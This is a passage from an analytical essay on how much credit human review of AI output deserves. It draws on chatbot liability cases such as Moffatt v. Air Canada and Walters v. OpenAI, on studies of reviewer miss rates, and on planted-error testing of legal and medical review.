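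Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight back. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days and one day before the return flight. So it isn't clear that the rule on the page, as Rivers paraphrases it, excluded the return flight. Rivers did not discuss this.

Air Canada did not pay. On 5 February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the bot. Air Canada later argued that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

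Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented the procedure. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages seem to be $20 too low. Rivers reduced Moffatt's calculation of the overpayment by $10, but the two ticket prices in the decision add up to Moffatt's total. A second addition error reduced the damages by another $10.

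### The argument that the right answer was one click away

Air Canada first denied that it was liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not give the tribunal a copy. Finally, it argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the website.

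That argument deserves a fuller statement than the decision gives it. The bot's answer was wrong, but it linked to the page with the real policy, which the customer could have opened in seconds. A customer who is about to spend more than $1,600 and expects to get about half of it back has good reason to read the conditions first. A customer who doesn't is partly to blame for the loss.

This has some merit, since many people would trust a page of conditions over a chat reply, and the contradiction between the two would have been fairly easy to notice. The decision does not record whether Moffatt opened the link, though buying the tickets after reading the page would have been odd.

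Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way to know that one part was accurate and the other was not, so it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot.

The point about double-checking is the stronger one for a risk analyst. A link on a phrase usually offers more detail, and a customer who already has a deadline and the name of the form may not want any. Nothing in the decision indicates that Air Canada had asked customers to confirm the bot's answers on another page. The customer check that Air Canada assumed in its defence is therefore best described as an absent control.

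Air Canada was much better placed than its customers to check the chatbot's answer. It could have compared the answer with its policy once for every customer, whereas each customer would have had to do so separately, without knowing that anything was wrong. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) adds that it makes no sense to let a company choose which of its chatbot's statements to honour.

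### What kind of chatbot it was

The decision in Moffatt's case does not support calling the bot's error an AI hallucination, although the case often appears in lists of them. GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*, for example, calls the bot an "AI chatbot" and then discusses the tendency of generative models to make things up. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the bot, and he described it only as an automated system. The exchange also took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

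CBA National's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that an Air Canada spokesperson later said the bot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available". The tribunal never tested this statement, but it fits the date. The bot may still have used an older form of machine learning, for instance to match a question to a prepared answer. Barry Sookman's blog cites the same article for the view that the airline did not use AI to develop the bot, which is slightly more than the spokesperson said.

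If the bot did give prepared answers, a person had probably written the misleading text or failed to update it, and other customers who asked about bereavement fares would have received the same words. Checking the prepared answers against the policy pages once would have exposed the error. A single check would not have been enough for MyCity's chatbot, whose answers could change from one attempt to the next. The case therefore doesn't show how often language models go wrong. Its lesson about readers still applies to language models, because a customer sees only the answer and can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

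The case also carries little legal weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000 (Lerners, *It was my chatbot not me*). Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman, a technology lawyer, regrets that Rivers gave so little explanation of why Air Canada was negligent. He thinks the airline might have defended itself by describing how it had trained and tested the bot. Air Canada also seems not to have relied on website terms disclaiming liability, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a clear warning would have changed the result.

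### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court did consider warnings in Walters v. OpenAI, and they helped the company. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes how Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT in May 2023 about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document, and it replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real suit accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing the foundation.

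Riehl already had a copy of the complaint and a press release about it. He also sat on the foundation's board, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. Within an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it was at fault under the stricter standard that applies to public figures. Finally, Walters had admitted that the false statement did him no harm.

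The warnings mattered most to the first ground. OpenAI's court filing, available on Law360, quotes the warning under the text box at the time: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." In its terms of use, OpenAI told users to verify the text and take responsibility for it before publishing. Cason also relied on ChatGPT's statements to Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, before the foundation sued.

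The warning under the text box looked the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so it could not help Riehl decide which answers to check. The warning in the reply about the link gave him a specific reason to distrust any later summary of the complaint, but it did not stop him from asking again or stop ChatGPT from answering as if it had read the document.

It is hard to know how much either kind of warning helped Riehl catch the error, because he also had the document, knew the organisation, and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. A reader who saw the same warnings without these advantages might have missed it.

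| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Walters v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of the false answer | A customer booking a flight | A journalist on the board of the group that had sued |
| Warnings | None in evidence | A line under the text box, the terms of use, and replies in the conversation |
| What the reader could compare it with | A linked page on the same website | The complaint and a press release |
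| Reliance on the answer | Bought two full-price tickets | None, after about 90 minutes of research |
| Person harmed | The reader | Walters, if anyone, who was not part of the conversation |
| Result | Company liable | Company not liable |

The cases don't contradict each other, because they involve different legal claims in different countries. They do help separate two functions that people expect a warning or a link to serve, which are shifting legal responsibility from the company to the reader and getting errors caught. It can be enough for shifting responsibility that the company displayed the warning and the reader knew of it. To catch an error, the reader has to act on the warning and have the means to find out what is true. In Walters, the company was not liable and the reader caught the error, but the warnings may not deserve credit for both.

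If Riehl had known nothing about the foundation and had published the accusation, the error would have reached his readers despite the same warnings. Walters could not have prevented this, because OpenAI warned its users, not the people they ask about. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that Walters's chances against OpenAI would still be slim, but better against the publication. It argues that this is good policy because it gives AI companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to verify what they print.

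That works well for a newspaper, which has editors and can be sued, but less well for a customer on a booking page, who has no training in verification and no one else to ask. Companies may also put more effort into warnings than into accuracy if warnings are enough to protect them. Cason's ruling does not treat warnings as enough on their own, because she also relied on expert evidence that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce hallucinations, which Walters did not rebut. Goldman, a law professor, considers the lawsuit too weak to offer more than limited guidance, but he notes that lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers can defeat a defamation claim.

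In *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) doubts that courts will always give disclaimers so much weight. She argues that as people trust AI more, it becomes harder to maintain that a reasonable user would not take its answers as fact.

### The German rulings of 2026

Munich's regional court, which held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, was less receptive to the idea that readers should check such claims. According to its judgment (LG München I, 2026), searches in January 2026 that combined a publisher's name with the German word for a scam produced overviews linking the publisher to subscription traps and other dubious practices. The publisher said that Google's system had confused it with unrelated companies.

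Google argued that users can check the linked sources and know not to trust AI blindly. A German court rejected this defence, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*. The court treated the false claims as Google's own statements because the overview made new assertions rather than only pointing to other people's pages.

The links would have been of limited use to a reader anyway. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, none of them connected the publisher to the companies in question. In Moffatt's case, one page contradicted the bot, but here a reader would have had to open every link and notice that the connection was missing. The reader could also easily have mistaken a page warning about a different company for confirmation.

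The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. According to the publisher, a search on 10 February still returned much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. So even a complaint from the company concerned, which knew the claims were false, did not get them corrected quickly.

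The ruling granted only an interim injunction (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), and another court soon took a different view. On 1 June the Berlin II regional court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. The court reasoned that users understand such texts as summaries of information on other websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two cases involved different legal claims, but the courts also disagreed about how an ordinary reader understands these summaries.

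The law firm Grünecker considers another part of the Munich ruling potentially more important. The court suggested that once someone notifies a search provider of a potentially unlawful statement, the provider may have to verify whether the underlying sources support it. The check would then be done by a company that can correct the answer for everyone, but, like New York's corrections to its chatbot, it would come too late for people who had already read the answer.

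### How often readers open the sources

A risk analyst needs to know what readers actually do, which may differ from what a court decides a reasonable reader would do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of Google users and found that, on pages with an AI Overview, they clicked on a source it cited in just 1% of visits.

| Share of visits in which users | With an AI Overview | Without one |
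|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result link | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The overviews may not have caused these differences. Google shows them more for some kinds of query than others, and a person with a simple question may stop after one page anyway. People can also have good reasons not to open a source. Someone who wants to know an actor's age hardly needs to verify it, and some users may check an answer against the ordinary results instead. But people also click on sources to read more about a subject, so the 1% overstates how often they were checking.

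The figure gives an idea of how little protection the links provide in everyday use, though it doesn't measure how carefully people check answers that matter to them. If a thousand people see a false overview, about ten will open a cited source, and some of those will find the same mistake there.

Chatbot users seem to look at references more often, though still not often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) includes a user study in which participants hovered over ChatGPT's references (which can bring up a short preview) about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. These were the highest rates of any system tested. If 12% of readers opened the source of a false answer and half of them noticed the problem, 94% of readers would still believe the answer unless something else made them doubt it.

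Participants gave high satisfaction scores, mostly above 4.0, even to systems with less accurate references. The researchers call this a possible "trust gap" and suggest that people judged answers by how plausible they seemed, but say the question needs further study.

These results show that poor references did not make users noticeably unhappy, but not that references increase trust, because satisfied users may have just liked the answers. A test of whether references increase trust would give different people the same answer with supporting links, irrelevant links or no links. If irrelevant links raised trust as much as supporting ones, an unsupported answer would be safer without links.

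People probably check more when their own money is at stake. Moffatt was careful enough to phone the airline, keep a screenshot and apply within a week. But Moffatt took these steps to find out the price and follow the bot's instructions, and didn't check the instructions because there was no reason to suspect them.

A company that wants customers to see a rule can show it to them instead of linking to it. Air Canada's bot could have displayed the sentence from the policy page word for word, and the booking page could have repeated it before a customer who had asked about bereavement fares paid the full price. The airline could then have counted how many customers still applied for the discount after travelling, which would have shown whether customers were reading the rule.

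## How much credit the evidence supports

The table lists the main cases. The fourth column, the type of failure, is an interpretation, because no court or auditor sorted the failures this way. The last column gives the simplest check that would probably have caught each failure.

| Case | Control assumed | Evidence that someone assumed it | How it failed | Who found the error | Check that would have caught it |
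|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | A colleague's research and a second lawyer's reading | Sworn testimony, after the judge threatened sanctions | Dependent and incapable; Schwartz also overrode a failed search | Opposing lawyers | Looking up each citation |
| Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority | Review by several partners, and a ban on AI | Unsworn statements at a hearing | Apparently absent, with each partner relying on others | Opposing lawyers | Looking up one case |
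| Sullivan & Cromwell | An AI policy and a separate citation review | The firm's letter to the judge | Policy skipped; reason for the review's failure unknown | Opposing lawyers | Comparing each citation with its source |
| Orders by Judges Neals and Wingate | Several levels of review in chambers | The judges' letters | Skipped | The defendants' side | The usual review, before docketing |
| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue | Three rounds of AI review | The lawyer's sworn account, which the judge largely disbelieved | Skipped citation check; AI rounds probably incapable | Another defendant's lawyer | Looking up each citation |
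| Brooks v. Lowe's | Claude's correction of its own draft | The lawyer's explanation to the court | Dependent, and nobody read the new version | The judge | Comparing the final quotations with the decisions |
| Deloitte's report | The firm's quality assurance | The client's letter, after the errors became public | Skipped, by Deloitte's later account | A welfare academic | Looking up each reference |
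| West Midlands Police | Careful assessment of intelligence | The chief constable's statement to Parliament | Skipped for some of the material | Journalists started the questioning | Searching old fixture lists |
| Google's answer about eating rocks | Grounding in top web results | Google's statement, after the errors | Incapable, because the page supported the answer | Users | Judging whether the page was reliable |
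| MyCity chatbot | Answers drawn from official pages | The mayor's remarks at the launch | Uncertain; probably incapable where a page lacked the rule | Reporters | Repeated tests of common legal questions |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Customers following a link | The airline's argument in litigation | Absent | The customer, after the airline refused a refund | Comparing the bot's answer with the policy page |

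Most of the evidence in the third column was produced after the error, when the people involved had to satisfy a judge, a client or a committee. The mayor's remarks are the clearest exception.

In every row, someone outside the organisation found the error or first raised questions. That doesn't mean internal checks never work. If a colleague finds an invented case before a filing, she deletes it and it never appears in a judge's opinion. Wilkins's clerk in Brooks found invented quotations in the first draft, and the public knows about it only because the second draft also had errors.

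### What a collection of failures can show

Lawyers and reporters usually cite Damien Charlotin's collection. It held 1,870 cases worldwide on 11 August 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). By 10 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company blog Vaquill.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, covers legal decisions about content that generative AI made up. Charlotin says it doesn't track all fake citations, which are more numerous, though it includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The Straits Times cautions that the database isn't definitive because it relies partly on people sending in cases.

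Calculating a check's miss rate takes two numbers, the errors it let through and all the errors it faced. The database has only part of the first, because it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not mention. It does not have the second at all. Suppose all 2,184 cases had gone through a review. The database would look the same whether reviewers had faced 3,000 bad filings in total and missed 73% of them, or had faced 200,000 and missed about 1%.

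Many of the filings had no second reader. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, although Willison, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes the entries as cases where a lawyer was caught. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) gives 83% in a separate Canadian count. Self-represented cases provide little evidence about whether a partner's review works.

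The trend is also hard to interpret. Legal Reader counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. Canada's count rose from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026. A fall could mean that lawyers check more, that newer models invent less, or that judges have stopped writing about such cases. England and Wales have no official figures, but GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026) relays a count by Guardian journalists of at least 25 cases in 2026.

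Case collections are more useful for showing which kinds of error get through. The analysis in Legal Reader sorted 3,609 errors into fabricated citations (53%), misrepresented cases (26%) and false quotations (20%). A check that only confirms whether a case exists would have missed nearly half of them. The real share of misrepresentations and false quotations is probably higher, because invented cases are the easiest to find and prove. AEI (2026) quotes a similar view, that fake cases are easier to recognise than false material attributed to real ones.

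### How much people catch when someone counts

Researchers can measure a miss rate only if they know where all the errors are. Most of the recent studies come from medicine, partly because hospitals already rely on human review of AI output. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, found that over 80% of AI-written clinical notes were free of significant errors. They concluded that clinicians must still review the notes carefully because a few errors could cause serious harm. The safety of relying on that review depends on how many of the bad notes clinicians catch.

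*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, a paper from June 2026, calls it an open question how reliably people can identify hallucinations. There seems to be no published measurement of how many invented citations lawyers catch, so the figures below come from related tasks.

The closest thing to a direct miss rate comes from *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), in which two groups corrected machine translations of specialised texts. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

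| | Language-technology experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the machine got wrong | 353 | 358 |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The difference between the groups in the study was not statistically significant, so it is not enough to conclude that translators are worse at this. But both groups were supposed to find and correct errors, and they left between a fifth and a third or more of the wrong passages uncorrected. Reviewers also introduced new errors, which a miss rate doesn't include.

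*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

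Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score averages all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three where both received sound advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. This doesn't measure how often physicians missed bad advice, since a physician can reject it and still get the diagnosis wrong. Because every participant had received the training, the result doesn't show that the training was useless, but it does suggest that a firm should not assume its training modules have solved the problem.

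*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of a remedy, in which 72 physicians again received advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike the permanent warning under a chatbot's text box, the traffic light marked which answers to distrust. A green light on a wrong answer would presumably do harm.

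Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and on those accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated and each suggestion was a category, so the size of these drops may not carry over to written drafts. The first ten suggestions gave the AI a good record, as any reliable tool or colleague might have, and LoDuca came to trust Schwartz because of such a record.

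Some results are much better. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, such as omissions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3%, and attending physicians and residents 80.0%. These readers were looking for errors in a type of text they knew well, and some of the planted errors were spelling mistakes. Even so, a miss rate of about 11% is respectable for a human reader. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* says that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors that matter clinically, which is a similar rate on harder material.

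*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides evidence that professionals do not simply copy what AI gives them. In a trial in real clinics, researchers tried to distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with and without chatbot support, and did no better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely in that setting, but the analysis did not test whether a physician would notice a false statement from the chatbot.

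Differences in how easily errors can be checked probably explain some of the spread. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so lawyers would probably miss more misdescribed holdings than nonexistent cases.

The order of difficulty was the same for an automated checker. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and let models search legal databases and the web. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that, in the same project, GPT-5 caught all the nonexistent citations, 84.0% of the misrepresented ones and 82.6% of the misquotations. It also found more than ten citation typos in appellate briefs written before language models, which their human authors had missed.

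However, GPT-5 raised many false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that it caught 84.4% of errors (its recall) and had an F1 score of 55.0%, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are right. If both figures come from the same totals, precision was about 41%, so about six in ten alarms were false.

In the studies that allow a rough estimate, people who know they are supposed to find errors miss between about 10% and nearly 40% of them. For a lawyer who looks up every citation, a 10% miss rate seems reasonable for invented cases, and may even be too high, but it would be too low for misdescribed holdings. These figures don't include errors that got through because no review took place.

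### Working out what gets through

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm produces 1,000 drafts a year with AI, and 50 of them contain a fabricated citation. The firm assumes its reviewers will miss 10% of those 50, so it expects 5 to get through.

Suppose that lawyers skip the review 20% of the time. A skipped review misses every bad draft, and the other 80% of reviews miss one in ten, as before. The miss rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, and 14 bad drafts get through. Most of them get through because the review was skipped, although the lawyers who did review caught bad drafts at the rate the firm expected.

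The firm adds a second review of the same quality. If the two reviews are independent, their combined miss rate is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8%, and 4 drafts get through. If the second reviewer trusts the first without checking in half the cases, the rate is 0.28 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28), or about 18%, and 9 get through. If both lawyers always skip the same drafts, for example the urgent ones, the rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 21%.

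| Arrangement | Miss rate | Bad drafts that get through, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One review, always carried out | 10% | 5 |
| One review, skipped 20% of the time | 28% | 14 |
| Two such reviews, independent | 8% | 4 |
| Two such reviews, the second trusting the first half the time | 18% | 9 |
| Two such reviews, skipped on the same drafts | 21% | 10 |

A risk analyst who assumed that each of two reviews misses 10% of bad drafts, and multiplied the two rates, would expect one escape every two years. The firm would have between 4 and 10 a year. In the last row, adding reviewers would hardly help, because 10 of the 50 bad drafts never reach a reviewer.

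Reviewers of different kinds may be more independent of each other than two lawyers at the same firm. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of papers flagged largely different paragraphs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and tools that flagged every sentence would have caught all 100.

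### Planting known errors

A firm can replace the invented 10% with a measurement. Someone who does not take part in the reviews puts one known error into each of 40 drafts, sends them through the normal process, and counts how many of those errors remain. If reviewers miss 6, the measured miss rate is 15%.

Forty errors is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. With p for the share missed, n for the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, its two ends are

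(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 misses out of 40, this gives an interval of about 7% to 29%. The result is therefore consistent with both the 10% miss rate the firm believed its review had and a miss rate of 28%. A cautious analyst would use the upper end and expect 14 or 15 of the 50 bad drafts to get through, rather than 7 or 8. With 60 misses out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 12% to 19%. If the review had caught all 40 errors, the upper end would still be about 9%.

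The formula treats each planted error as an independent trial. If one reviewer missed all six, the firm has learned something about that reviewer but little about its review process.

As in a test of an AI checker, the planted errors should include every kind that matters, with enough examples to calculate a separate interval for each. They should include omissions, because all seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were deletions of information from a paper. The legal equivalent might be a brief that cites a decision without mentioning that a higher court later reversed it.

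Medical researchers have worked out some of the practical details of testing reviewers with planted errors. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a resident inserted errors into 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists then decided together which to keep, leaving 397, or about four per report. Another 20 reports had no planted errors, so that a reader who flagged everything would not score well. Four errors per report may be too many for a test of legal review, because a reviewer who has found three will look harder for a fourth. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) limited the number of errors per document to keep its benchmark of financial documents realistic.

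If a planted citation were left in a filed brief, the firm would have put a fabricated citation there on purpose. Whoever plants the errors needs to keep a list and remove every one before filing, whether or not a reviewer found it. Planting errors in copies of finished briefs is safer, but reviewers may then guess they are being tested.

Such a test can also show that a check deserves no credit. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from published sources and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four unrelated passages. It caught none of the 40 entries swapped between rows or columns, and it cited page numbers as the source of wrong entries.

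### Whether reviewers behave differently when tested

People may check more carefully when they know someone is checking them. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared writers who had been warned about AI detection with writers who had not. Judges who saw one text from each group picked the warned writer's as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had expected the warned writers to edit more carefully. The effect is small, and reviewing a brief is a different task. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability and other factors.

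The objection is right about announced tests. A reviewer who knows that today's draft is a test will not skip it, so the result measures how well she checks but not how often. If the firm measures a 15% miss rate this way and lawyers skip one review in five, the miss rate in ordinary work is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 32%, and 16 of the 50 bad drafts would get through.

The firm can reduce the problem by telling reviewers that it plants errors but not when, and by planting them in ordinary drafts with ordinary deadlines. If the prospect of a test makes people more careful all year, the improvement is real but lasts only as long as the tests do. Errors should also be about as rare as in normal work. Half of the recommendations in the two trials with physicians were wrong, whereas a lawyer in the invented firm finds nothing wrong in 19 drafts out of 20 and may start to expect that. Even with these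 precautions, the measured rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

Asking reviewers how careful they were is a poor alternative. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, both those whose answers improved after using AI and those whose answers got worse rated it as more influential than the other students did. They apparently noticed that AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement.

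### Records that justify the credit

A planted-error test covers a few drafts. To apply its result to the rest, the firm needs evidence that they got the same check. A signed and dated list of the sources the reviewer opened would provide that evidence if it also identified the version of the draft and included a copy of each page. The firm could then use the share of filings without such a record to estimate how often people skip the check, since skipped checks caused most of the damage in the example.

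Mondaq advises lawyers to record which lawyer verified which citations and when, mainly in high-risk filings, where the record can later demonstrate good faith. That is sensible advice for a lawyer who fears sanctions, but a risk analyst needs the record for every filing, because lawyers may skip the check most often on filings that seem routine.

A certificate is much weaker evidence. Since 15 June 2026 Florida has required everyone who signs a filing to certify that they have verified any AI-generated content. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the rule as covering whether the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Those are the right checks, but Lindsay also included them when she described her typical process in Jimenez-Fogarty. An entry written by the checking tool is no better than a certificate unless a person can open the page it cites, as the false page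 numbers in the data extraction study show.

The firm also needs a rule for when a reviewer can't find a source, so that nobody explains away a failed search as Schwartz did with "Varghese". The source should be removed from the brief unless someone produces a copy from a court or a legal database. Lawyers will occasionally lose a genuine but obscure decision this way, which seems a minor loss.

As the Brooks brief showed, a reviewer has to check again after any edit to a citation or quotation. Software can list the changes since the last check so the reviewer doesn't have to start over.

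### What the checking costs

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that looking up the citations in a draft takes an hour, so the firm spends 800 hours a year on the reviews its lawyers actually carry out. A second, independent review would take another 800 hours and stop about 10 more bad drafts. Making sure nobody skips the first review would take only 200 hours, plus time for keeping records, and stop 9 more. A firm in this position should stop reviews from being skipped before it adds a second reviewer.

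An hour would not be enough to read every decision. A firm could look up every citation but read only the decisions the argument depends on, which is close to the standard Judge Cushing applied to Mack in the Chicago case. The firm would then have to accept a higher miss rate for misdescribed holdings in the rest of the brief, and record that rate separately instead of claiming one figure for everything.

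Automation can make checking faster and cheaper. In the radiology test by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors and took 3.5 seconds and $0.03 per report, compared with 25.1 seconds and $0.42 for the fastest human reader. Checking a legal citation takes more work because the checker has to find an outside document. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. They add that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. Self-represented litigants, who account for most of the American cases, often lack these subscriptions.

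The decision to use AI at all should also account for the time checking takes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study by Dartmouth researchers of a patient portal that drafts doctors' replies, and reports that errors and unnecessary details can leave doctors with more editing. If a tool saves a lawyer two hours of drafting and a proper check takes three, the firm saves time only by skipping part of the check, so its risk analysis should not give the check full credit.
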